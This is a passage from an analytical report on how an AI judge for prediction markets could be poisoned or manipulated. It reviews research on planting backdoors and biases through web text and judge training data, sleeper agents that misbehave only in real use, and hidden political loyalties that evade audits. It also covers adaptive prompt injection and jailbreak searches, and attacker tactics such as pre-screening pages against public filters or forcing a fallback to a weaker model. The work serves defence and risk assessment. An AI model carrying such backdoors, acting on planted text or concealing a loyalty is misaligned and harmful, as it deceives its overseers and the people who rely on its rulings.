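Most of those 190,000 attempts would be wasted on pages without a comment section. An attacker who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts, or 250 / (0.719 × 0.055). Graf and colleagues don't give this figure, but it follows from their percentages. It is probably too low for an attack on real websites, because they counted pages that display comments, whether or not a visitor could add one. In their breakdown of comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent, had a form that anyone could use without an account. Many websites also hold comments for approval or block automated posts. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted only on their own test websites, so they couldn't measure how many comments a moderator would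 have deleted.

Another reason for caution is that the comments were short. They averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents that made models produce gibberish averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 of those documents. If the effect depends on the total amount of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set to match the documents' 420,000 tokens, which is close to the 10,000 exchanges in the brand experiment. That would mean posting on about 210,000 pages with comments, or on more than six million pages chosen at random.

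An attacker could, however, choose pages more carefully. Real comments survived the filters about as often as poisoned ones (7.2 percent against 5.5), so rejection seems to depend mainly on the rest of the page, not the comment. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival did not improve significantly. But the filters are public, so an attacker could run them on existing pages first and post only on those that pass. If those pages still passed with the comment added, the only remaining obstacle would be text extraction, and about 350 posts could yield 250 documents. This is the attacker's best case, and the method works only against a developer whose filters are known. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish theirs in full.

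No published experiment reports what such a campaign would cost. A single program posting once every ten seconds would take about 18 hours to cover 6,300 pages and 22 days to cover 190,000. Finding suitable pages, getting past spam protection and hiding that all the posts come from one person would probably cost more than the posting itself.

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements, which would avoid those problems, doesn't work. Advertising networks fill the space on a page only when a browser opens it, and a crawler such as Common Crawl's saves the page before that happens. Of the more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, 93 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but usually inside a separate frame whose text the crawler couldn't read, and none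 of the readable text came from an advertiser.

### What filtering can and can't do

Filtering increases the number of documents an attacker has to publish, but doesn't put an upper limit on it. If a filter removes a share *r* of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish *n*/(1 − *r*) for *n* to remain. For 250 to remain, the attacker has to publish 2,500 if the filter removes 90 percent, 25,000 if it removes 99 percent, and 250,000 if it removes 99.9 percent.

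Each extra nine in a filter's catch rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the attacker's work by ten. That may make the attack pointless for someone who writes every document by hand, but someone with software that posts automatically may only have to wait longer. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters would have to catch nearly all poisoned documents to be a reliable defence.

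The calculation assumes that the filter catches each document independently, but an attacker who publishes ten times as much also gives the developer ten times as many chances to notice a pattern. If 25,000 comments contain the same strange phrase and a developer spots it in one, the developer can find and remove them all with a simple search. A subtle preference expressed in different words each time is much harder to search for.

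Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, and Graf and colleagues tested how often poison survives this. Only 1.2 percent of the gibberish attacks survived, and a jailbreak's trigger phrase survived in 6.7 percent of documents, but a plain claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. To have 250 poisoned documents left after rewriting, an attacker would need about 21,000 with gibberish but fewer than 400 with a simple opinion. The best evidence we have on document counts is therefore for the attack that rewriting removes most easily.

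Developers could also discard all comment sections before training, so that poisoned comments would have no effect, however many someone posted. Graf and colleagues propose this, along with giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Neither measure would stop an attacker who runs their own websites.

### Campaigns that have already happened

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison an image dataset, and found none. In one dataset, they checked every domain that hosted more than ten images and found only one that had changed owners and replaced its images. It belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

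The best-documented campaign since then is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in huge quantities. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions. But according to the news site Meduza (2025), NewsGuard described the network as "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning the pages they look up when answering. When a chatbot repeats a false claim it found in a search, that claim may never have been in its training data.

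A later audit found that chatbots repeated disinformation much less often. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Of the answers, 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The two tests used different questions, so neither result disproves the other.

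The Pravda network's articles have reached places where developers collect training data. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, reported that Wikipedia articles often cited the network's domains. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported an audit that found articles from Pravda and another network, Glassbridge, in Common Crawl. DFRLab also found what it calls "further signs of LLM ingestion" and considers it almost certain that the Pravda network is meant to influence language models.

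Outsiders can get a large amount of text into an archive that developers use. Nobody has shown how much of it got through any particular company's filters, or that it changed any particular model's behaviour. The network has published millions of articles, and even if filters removed 99 percent of one million, 10,000 would be left. Yet the chatbots in the later audit rarely repeated its claims. This may be because a great deal of accurate reporting contradicts false claims about the war, whereas nothing in the clean data contradicts what a model learns about a made-up trigger phrase.

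### When the attacker has to act

If the organiser of the bridge market names a model that is already public, the announcement comes too late to prompt any poisoning. If the organiser names a future model instead, the difficulty of poisoning it matters a great deal. In the earlier example, an attacker has 90 days between the announcement on 1 December 2026 and the date the last outside text enters training, 1 March 2027. To reach 190,000 random pages, they would have to post on about 2,100 a day, which requires software. Reaching 6,300 pages with comments takes 70 posts a day, which one person could manage by hand. If Wikipedia keeps to the schedule that Carlini and colleagues described, it will also take at least five snapshots in that period.

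The attacker might still miss the deadline. A crawler has to visit each page after the comment appears, and the developer has to use that crawl. Developers may also finish collecting web pages for pretraining months before post-training brings in the last outside text. A comment posted in February could then be too late, even though training continues until March. The organiser can't count on this, because companies rarely publish these dates in advance.

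An attacker can also plant text before any announcement, in the hope that some model trained on it will later become a judge. Hall is right that the payoff from this speculative poisoning is uncertain. The attacker has to commit resources now for a chance that may come a year or more later, and the model may never judge anything they can bet on.

The earlier condition for a profitable attack, *p* × *V* > *C*, then becomes

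q × p × V > C

where *q* is the chance that a poisoned model becomes a judge, *p* is the chance that the poison then produces the false rulings the attacker wants, *V* is what those rulings are worth, and *C* is the cost of the campaign. Suppose a campaign costs $10,000, the poisoned model has a 20 percent chance of becoming a judge, and the poison has a 10 percent chance of working. These numbers are invented, but with them the attacker needs possible winnings of more than $500,000 to expect a profit. A single small market would never justify that. If each false ruling brought in $10,000, about 50 markets would.

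Hall's recommendation that platforms settle on standard models makes those 50 markets more likely. It also raises *q*, because attackers can guess that the standard judge will come from one of a few large companies. They may not need to guess which one, since several developers can collect the same page. The text also stays in old snapshots, so a developer who reuses them could train later models on it.

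The attacker doesn't have to know what the future markets will be about. A backdoor that makes a model answer "yes" whenever it sees an odd phrase would be useful in any yes-or-no market, if it survives post-training and the attacker can get the phrase into the evidence. A planted belief that builders' press releases are reliable would help only in construction markets. Neither attack has a method as simple and well tested as the one for making a model produce gibberish.

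An organiser can reduce the risk of speculative poisoning by choosing a model whose training ended before many people expected AI to settle bets. Such a model will usually be weaker than the latest ones, and if it is hosted, its developer may retire it before the market closes. Choosing an older model also doesn't protect against text that people planted for other reasons. The Pravda network, for example, was publishing before Hall proposed AI judges, so an older model used to decide who controls a Ukrainian town may have been trained on its articles.

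## Whether poisoned training survives and can change a verdict

For poisoned training data to help an attacker, the behaviour it plants has to survive post-training, which developers run mostly on data they have chosen themselves. The behaviour also has to be able to turn a "no" into a "yes", and making the model output gibberish can't do that.

Researchers began seriously testing whether poisoning survives later training in 2024. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Souly and colleagues point out that the larger models in that experiment were trained on less text than is usual for their size. In *Sleeper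 Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave whenever a marker in the input suggested that the model was in real use. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning, and an attacker who only posts text on the web would not.

### A planted command that survived

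Hu and colleagues tracked their planted command, which downloads and runs an attacker's program, through every stage of training. They trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1 percent of those tokens. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands into a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

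They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might mention without any help from the attacker. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary text: at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary text: per attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: per attempt |
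|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The attack succeeded more often in larger models for both triggers, although results varied widely between runs. At 4 billion parameters, the rare string worked on 3.8 percent of prompts in one run and 20 percent in another. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts, and models trained on clean data never produced it. The poisoned models also did as well as the clean ones on standard tests, so an organiser who only checks a candidate judge's competence would not detect the poisoning.

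Post-training made the backdoor easier to set off. After pretraining alone, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command on 30 percent of the prompts with an ordinary-text trigger. Supervised fine-tuning raised that rate to 92 percent, and the later stages changed it little. Hu and colleagues explain that a model has to learn the format of instructions and replies before it can act on what it learned from the poisoned data.

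The wording of the poison strongly affected the results. The figures in the table come from documents, such as manuals and forum answers, that state as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The researchers also tried imitation conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. With these conversations, the largest models produced the command on only 3.2 percent of prompts for the ordinary-text trigger and almost never for the rare string. The researchers suggest that models learn a habit from the conversations, which later training overwrites, but learn a belief from the documents, which clean training never corrects.

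Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that many people use, because the attacker needs the program to run only once. It overstates the danger to a market, whose judge rules once or by the majority of a few runs. In the largest models, the rare string worked in 1.8 percent of attempts overall, but about 17 percent of the time on the 10.5 percent of prompts where it ever worked. If that rate were the same for each of those prompts, a majority of three runs would cut it to about 8 percent. The ordinary-text trigger worked 55 percent of the time on the prompts where it ever worked, and a majority vote wouldn't reduce that.

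Freezing the judge partly removes this protection. An attacker who planted the trigger can use the notice period to test many draft articles containing it on the judge, then publish one in which the trigger reliably works.

The number of poisoned documents needed is a bigger obstacle. In a single training run with 2,500 documents instead of 500,000, the rare string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts and in 0.07 percent of attempts. At the odds given earlier, an attacker who had to rely on comments posted on random web pages would have to try roughly 380 million pages to place 500,000 comments.

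### A planted preference that mostly faded

Someone betting on the bridge would gain more from an AI judge biased toward builders than from one that outputs a command. Graf and colleagues tested a planted preference, and fine-tuning removed most of it.

They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with the brand exchanges mentioned earlier. For each of three pairs of companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 exchanges, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two versions of an answer that differed only in which company was favoured. An unbiased model would assign the higher probability to the attacker's version about half the time.

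With 0.1 percent of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model picked the attacker's version 71.5 percent of the time before any post-training. A clean model of the same size did so 52.5 percent of the time, a difference of 19 points. Fine-tuning both models on clean chat and safety examples reduced the difference to 2.6 points.

| Model size | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share kept |
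|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two largest models kept the least of the shift after fine-tuning. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a dose one hundredth as large left a shift of 2.3 points after fine-tuning, almost the same as the full dose left. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, shifts of two or three points may be noise. The researchers also tried exchanges without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which are harder for a developer's filters to detect. These shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, but none of that shift remained after fine-tuning.

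### Why the two results differ

It is tempting to conclude that triggers survive post-training and preferences don't. The experiments differ in too many other ways to support that.

Whether poisoning survives post-training probably depends on the trigger. Clean post-training data never contains a rare string of punctuation marks, so it doesn't teach the model to respond differently to one. But ordinary chat data includes many examples of answering questions and comparing options, and training on them could weaken a preference between two car makers.

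But the preference poison also resembled the imitation conversations that mostly failed for Hu and colleagues. It consisted of 40 exchanges for each pair of companies, repeated many times. The successful documents about the command covered 20 technical fields, with 500 topics in each, in 50 styles. A preference stated as fact in thousands of varied articles might have lasted longer.

Model size can't explain the whole difference. At 1.7 billion parameters, not far above the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, the ordinary-text trigger still worked on 52 percent of prompts. The number of later training stages can't explain it either, because the command survived three stages and the preference faded in one. The tests also differ. The command test counts a prompt as a success if the command appears once in 32 attempts, while the preference test compares the probabilities of two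 answers. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting a preference with varied factual documents and then giving the model the same post-training used in the command test. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Triggers don't always survive either. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2 percent) made the backdoor work more than 90 percent of the time. Clean preference training then switched it off. Hu and colleagues drew their preference data from the same collection, but training on it barely affected their planted command.

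One possible reason is that this data teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the refusal backdoor had changed, but has little to do with typing commands. If so, a planted behaviour lasts longest when later training doesn't cover its subject. Few developers have probably trained a model on whether a builder's press release proves that a bridge is open, so later training might do little to remove a planted rule about that.

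### What freezing does to a backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether more clean training would remove a backdoor. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Then they trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100 percent, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training data. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

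Fine-tuning by later users can have the same effect. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that representative backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, but that an attacker who controls a model before its release can build a backdoor that hardly weakens.

A frozen model version gets no such training, so a backdoor present when the organiser names the model will be just as strong on the day of the decision.

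### Poisoning the data that teaches a model to judge

An attacker can do far more damage with access to the examples that teach a model to judge. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to score answers from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10 percent of its 100,000 training examples. The trigger was a rare word that the attacker would include in their own answers. The researchers compared three levels of access.

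| Attacker's access | What the attacker controls | Average mark before | Average mark after | Answers with top marks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Work as an annotator | The text and its marks | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Full control | The text, its marks and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

An attacker limited to web pages can't give a bad answer a high mark in the training data, so they can only write good answers that contain the trigger and hope the model connects the two. The test had 80 questions, so one answer is 1.25 percent of the total. When the trigger was a writing style or a type of sentence instead of a rare word, web access didn't raise the marks. Even this level of access assumes that the attacker wrote a tenth of the judge's training examples, which is generous to the attacker.

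Full control requires far fewer poisoned examples. With 1 percent poisoned, the attacker's answers still got top marks 81 percent of the time, and the judge's agreement with another model, GPT-4o-mini, on clean answers fell by around 5 percent. With 10 percent poisoned, the judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini slightly more often than the clean judge did (45 percent against 42.5).

An organiser who trains their own judge has full control over its training, as does a stranger who uploads a specialised judge for others to download. A matching hash wouldn't reveal the poisoning, so traders have a reason to prefer a widely used general model to a custom-made judge, even if the custom one scores better on old disputes.

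Tong and colleagues also found that a simple repair, averaging the weights of two fine-tuned judges, stopped the triggered answers from getting top marks. An organiser could do this before the public commitment, but doing it afterwards would produce a different model from the one named.

In another test, they poisoned a small model that ranks search results by adding a trigger to 20,000 of its 200,000 training passages. The poisoned model ranked a document containing the trigger first for 97 percent of queries, compared with less than 1 percent for a clean version. A judge that searches for its own evidence relies on this kind of ranking. An attacker who corrupted the ranking could choose which article about the bridge the judge sees, without altering the judge itself.

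### A trigger in the case file or a general leaning

A backdoor can change a single ruling, but only if someone puts its trigger in the material the model reads. This is much easier in a grant application than in the sources the bridge market permits.

Someone who controls the fine-tuning can easily plant a yes-or-no ruling. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) taught six models to label harmful messages "safe" whenever a trigger, such as the word "pls", was present. The best version of the backdoor worked at least 96 percent of the time in four of the models, including one with 70 billion parameters, but only 15 percent of the time in the most resistant model. In one of the four, almost any extra word had the same effect. Nobody has shown that an attacker who only posts text on the web can plant such a false verdict. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed string, and they leave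 open whether more flexible behaviour would last equally well.

An ordinary-text trigger like theirs might avoid the delivery problem. If the trigger were the name of the bridge's builder, honest news reports would contain it, and the attacker wouldn't have to publish anything. But the trigger would also be much easier to discover, because traders who tried the judge on invented reports about the same builder would set it off too, and might wonder why it kept answering "yes".

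A general leaning, such as too much trust in press releases, needs no trigger and affects every case a little. Suppose an attacker holds the 20,000 contracts from the earlier example, and the bridge has a 70 percent chance of missing its deadline. A trigger that changed half of the "no" rulings to "yes" would add 0.7 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $7,000 to the attacker's expected winnings. A leaning that changed 2.6 percent of them would add $364. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because the 2.6 points that Graf and colleagues measured are not a rate of changed rulings. A leaning would matter most in close cases, such as whether opening one bus lane counts.

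Traders can also allow for a leaning if they test the judge and notice it, as Andrew Hall recommends for a model's quirks, but they can't allow for a secret trigger.

No published study appears to have changed a real ruling by poisoning a frontier model. In the pretraining experiments, the largest models had 13 billion parameters in the tests with gibberish and 4 billion in the tests with the planted command. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because success was still rising at the largest size they could afford to train. They also say nobody knows how midtraining, an extra stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining, affects poison. When the poison is in preference data, attacks become less successful as models get larger.

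### What an audit can find

During the notice period, traders can hire auditors to search the named model for planted behaviour. Their chances of finding it depend on whether they have the model's weights and whether they know what to look for.

Someone with the model's weights has a reasonable chance of finding a short trigger. Microsoft has built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks suspicious phrases for signs of a trigger. It worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it is better at finding a planted "yes" than a vague bias.

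The auditors of a betting judge also know which behaviour to fear, so they can run a cruder search. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments, added each one to some 150 test prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. For the bridge market, such a search would take 3.6 million runs and cost $18,000 at half a cent each. But the researchers had put the real trigger on their list. An auditor who suspected a two-word phrase would have 576 million combinations to try. Methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients never found the planted one and turned up general jailbreaks instead.

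A trigger may be readable from a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. However, an attacker who knows the method can train a model to defeat it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour of any kind. They train a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 everyday prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not what it does in rare situations, so prompts on which the two still differ point to hidden behaviour.

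One of the suspect models favoured redistribution, but only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models' answers differed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten scored 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by gushing messages about Harry Potter, the score was 0.74. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which an auditor of a betting judge might not think to do. If a judge treated press releases as reliable in every case, the copy would presumably learn to do the same, and the two models would give the same answers.

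Auditors of a hosted model can only send it text and read the answers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each model's output back to it as the next input, which makes the text drift towards the data used in fine-tuning. This exposed backdoors in five of six models. The method may work less well on poison planted during pretraining, where it makes up a tiny share of the data.

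A hidden loyalty is harder to expose this way. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70 percent of the intended situations. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured never detected the loyalty with a fixed set of prompts, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in up to 17 percent of attempts, and in at most 3 percent when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the training data.

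Auditors of the bridge market are in a better position, because they can guess who might benefit. They can invent pairs of cases that differ only in the builder's name, or in whether they include a press release or a news report, and compare the rulings. Detecting a difference of *d* between two rates near one half takes roughly 3.9/*d*² cases on each side, for an 80 percent chance of detection at the 5 percent significance level. A 19-point leaning would take about 110 cases a side and a 2.6-point leaning about 5,800. The larger test would cost only $58 to run at half a cent per ruling, but writing thousands of realistic and varied cases would cost more.

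Inspecting the training data would be more direct. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of the training conversations for anything worrying. It picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than when they made up more. Developers can run this check before releasing a model, but the organiser and the traders usually can't, because few companies publish their training data.

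## How far a long notice period helps attackers prepare inputs

Attackers can't poison a model's training data after training ends, but they can still write text for it to read. In the bridge market, an attacker has ten months to find an article that makes the judge wrongly answer "yes". How much ten months helps, compared with ten days, depends on how long such a search takes. Knowing the model's name helps less if articles tuned on one model often work on others too.

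### How quickly a search succeeds

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt to their target. In their automated search, one language model writes a text, a second scores how close the text brings the target to doing what the attacker wants, and the first uses the scores to write better attempts. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

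They ran this search on 80 test cases, with up to 800 attempts per case. In each case, an AI agent does office tasks and one of the documents it reads contains the attacker's text. The table compares the search with a single well-known attack that nobody had tuned for the model, on four models with no added defence.

| Model | Standard attack | Search | Median attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
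| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The median excludes failed searches. At half a cent per attempt, 58 attempts cost 29 cents, plus the cost of the models that write and score them.

The two success rates differ by 65 to 91 percentage points, which is a rough measure of how much practising on the exact model helps an attacker. It probably overstates the benefit, because an attacker who couldn't practise would choose a better attack than one every developer already knows.

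The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. It failed to break a quarter of the cases with GPT-5 Mini, but Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would break many of those too.

They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The search and the participants both attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69 percent of them, the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75 percent, and the participants together succeeded on all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people tried each combination while the search ran only once. But a public commitment also draws many attackers, since anyone with a stake in the bridge market can attack the judge, and only one of them has to succeed.

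### Hundreds of thousands of attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and participants got every model to show every kind of forbidden behaviour.

A later contest is closer to the bridge market because participants could change only part of what an agent read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants knew what the user had asked for and which action they had to cause, much as an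 attacker would know the prompt and the desired ruling in a market with a public commitment.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked.

The total includes the same trick used many times, so it may overstate how much patience helps an attacker. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 30 of the scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13. The calculation is rough because they didn't spread their attempts evenly, but it suggests that a strong model is easy to fool on some tasks and very hard to fool on others. An attacker might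 find a flaw in the bridge market within a day but still have found none in the next market after searching for ten months.

### Whether newer models hold out longer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. Seven hours is about 0.1 percent of the bridge market's ten-month notice period. Shortening the notice to one month would hardly hinder an attacker who needs a day.

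The cost in money varies even more between models. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks.

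More access also makes the search easier. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6*. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before the model's launch, according to a summary by the security company Penligent. AISI found some within hours, though its testers had far more inside information than an ordinary user.

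Each company's newer models generally resist jailbreaks better than its older ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that a security team found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and at least 11 for Fable 5, which the team lost access to before it had finished. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but the researchers warn that the overall averages understate the remaining weakness.

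Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for flaws, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to HEAL Security. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, announced a bypass. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the published outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

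Fable 5 may not have written those outputs, because when a request triggers a filter for subjects such as biology or hacking, Anthropic has the weaker Opus 4.8 answer instead and notifies the user. If a market named a hosted model as judge and the service applied the same rule, an attacker might add a passage about computer viruses to an article so that a weaker model than the announced one decides the case. The organiser would need a rule for such cases, for example that a ruling from a substitute model doesn't count.

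Much of this progress may not protect an AI judge, because companies have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at UK AISI, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological weapons or similar misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The 10-minute figure may be the better guide for an AI judge, since a false statement that a bridge is open contains nothing dangerous for a filter to catch. Developers also train models to ignore instructions planted in documents, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the two models' safety report, notes an improvement. But an article can mislead a judge without containing any instructions.

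### Why the judge has to read text from interested parties

The surest way to stop planted text from affecting an AI agent is to keep that text out of the agent's decisions. In some designs, the model plans all its actions before it opens any outside document, so no document can add one. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these designs because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their cases.

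An AI judge can't work this way, because its ruling is supposed to depend on what the documents contain. Many of those documents come from people who care about the outcome. The transport ministry wants to look punctual, the builder may have to pay a penalty for being late, and newspapers draw on press releases from both. In an arbitration or a grant round, the parties write most of the evidence themselves. A design that separates planning from reading could still stop an article from making the judge send an email or visit another website, but it couldn't stop the article from changing the judge's ruling.

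The organiser could instead have a second model screen the evidence for manipulation. Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters. With the most resistant one, their search still succeeded in 71 percent of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the median number of attempts rose from 13 to 46. That filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent. In a market, a filter that strict could throw out honest reports about the bridge, and an attacker could get it to block the one article that contradicts the attacker's claim.

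### Attacks on models that grade and approve

Developers often use one language model to score another's answers, so researchers have studied how to raise those scores. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to write preambles, which are instructions that another model receives before it answers a question. Cohere's Command R+ acted as the judge and scored each answer from 1 to 10 without access to the preambles. The small model learned to write preambles that led to higher scores.

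The researchers then had a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, score answers produced with the same preambles. They also tried simpler tricks that change a finished answer, and asked people who knew about the attacks to pick out the manipulated answers. The table gives the results for one small answering model.

| Method | Change in score, Command R+ | Change in score, GPT-3.5 | Answers that people flagged |
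|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned preambles | +0.64 | +0.49 | 20% |
| Presenting the answer as a revision | +0.32 | +0.13 | 88% |
| Adding a phrase tuned in earlier research | +0.12 | −0.25 | 92% |
| Making the answer longer | +0.02 | −0.22 | 48% |

People also flagged 16 percent of the untouched answers, so they could hardly tell which answers came from a tuned preamble. The preambles didn't improve accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions, where 25 percent of answers were right with or without them. The manipulated answers were better organised, with clear headings and steps, and Alazraki and colleagues suggest that this alone may explain the higher scores.

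About three quarters of the gain carried over to a judge that the attacker had never practised on. A neat layout may raise the scores from both judges, but a fixed phrase may work only on the model whose quirk it exploits. The researchers didn't tune any preambles on GPT-3.5, so we don't know how much better an attacker would have done by knowing the judge in advance. They tested only one new judge, and both judges are now old.

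In a grant round, half a point out of ten could move an application above many others. In the bridge market, it would matter only if the evidence were already close, because the judge gives a yes-or-no answer and tidying an article about an unopened bridge doesn't make it evidence that the bridge has opened.

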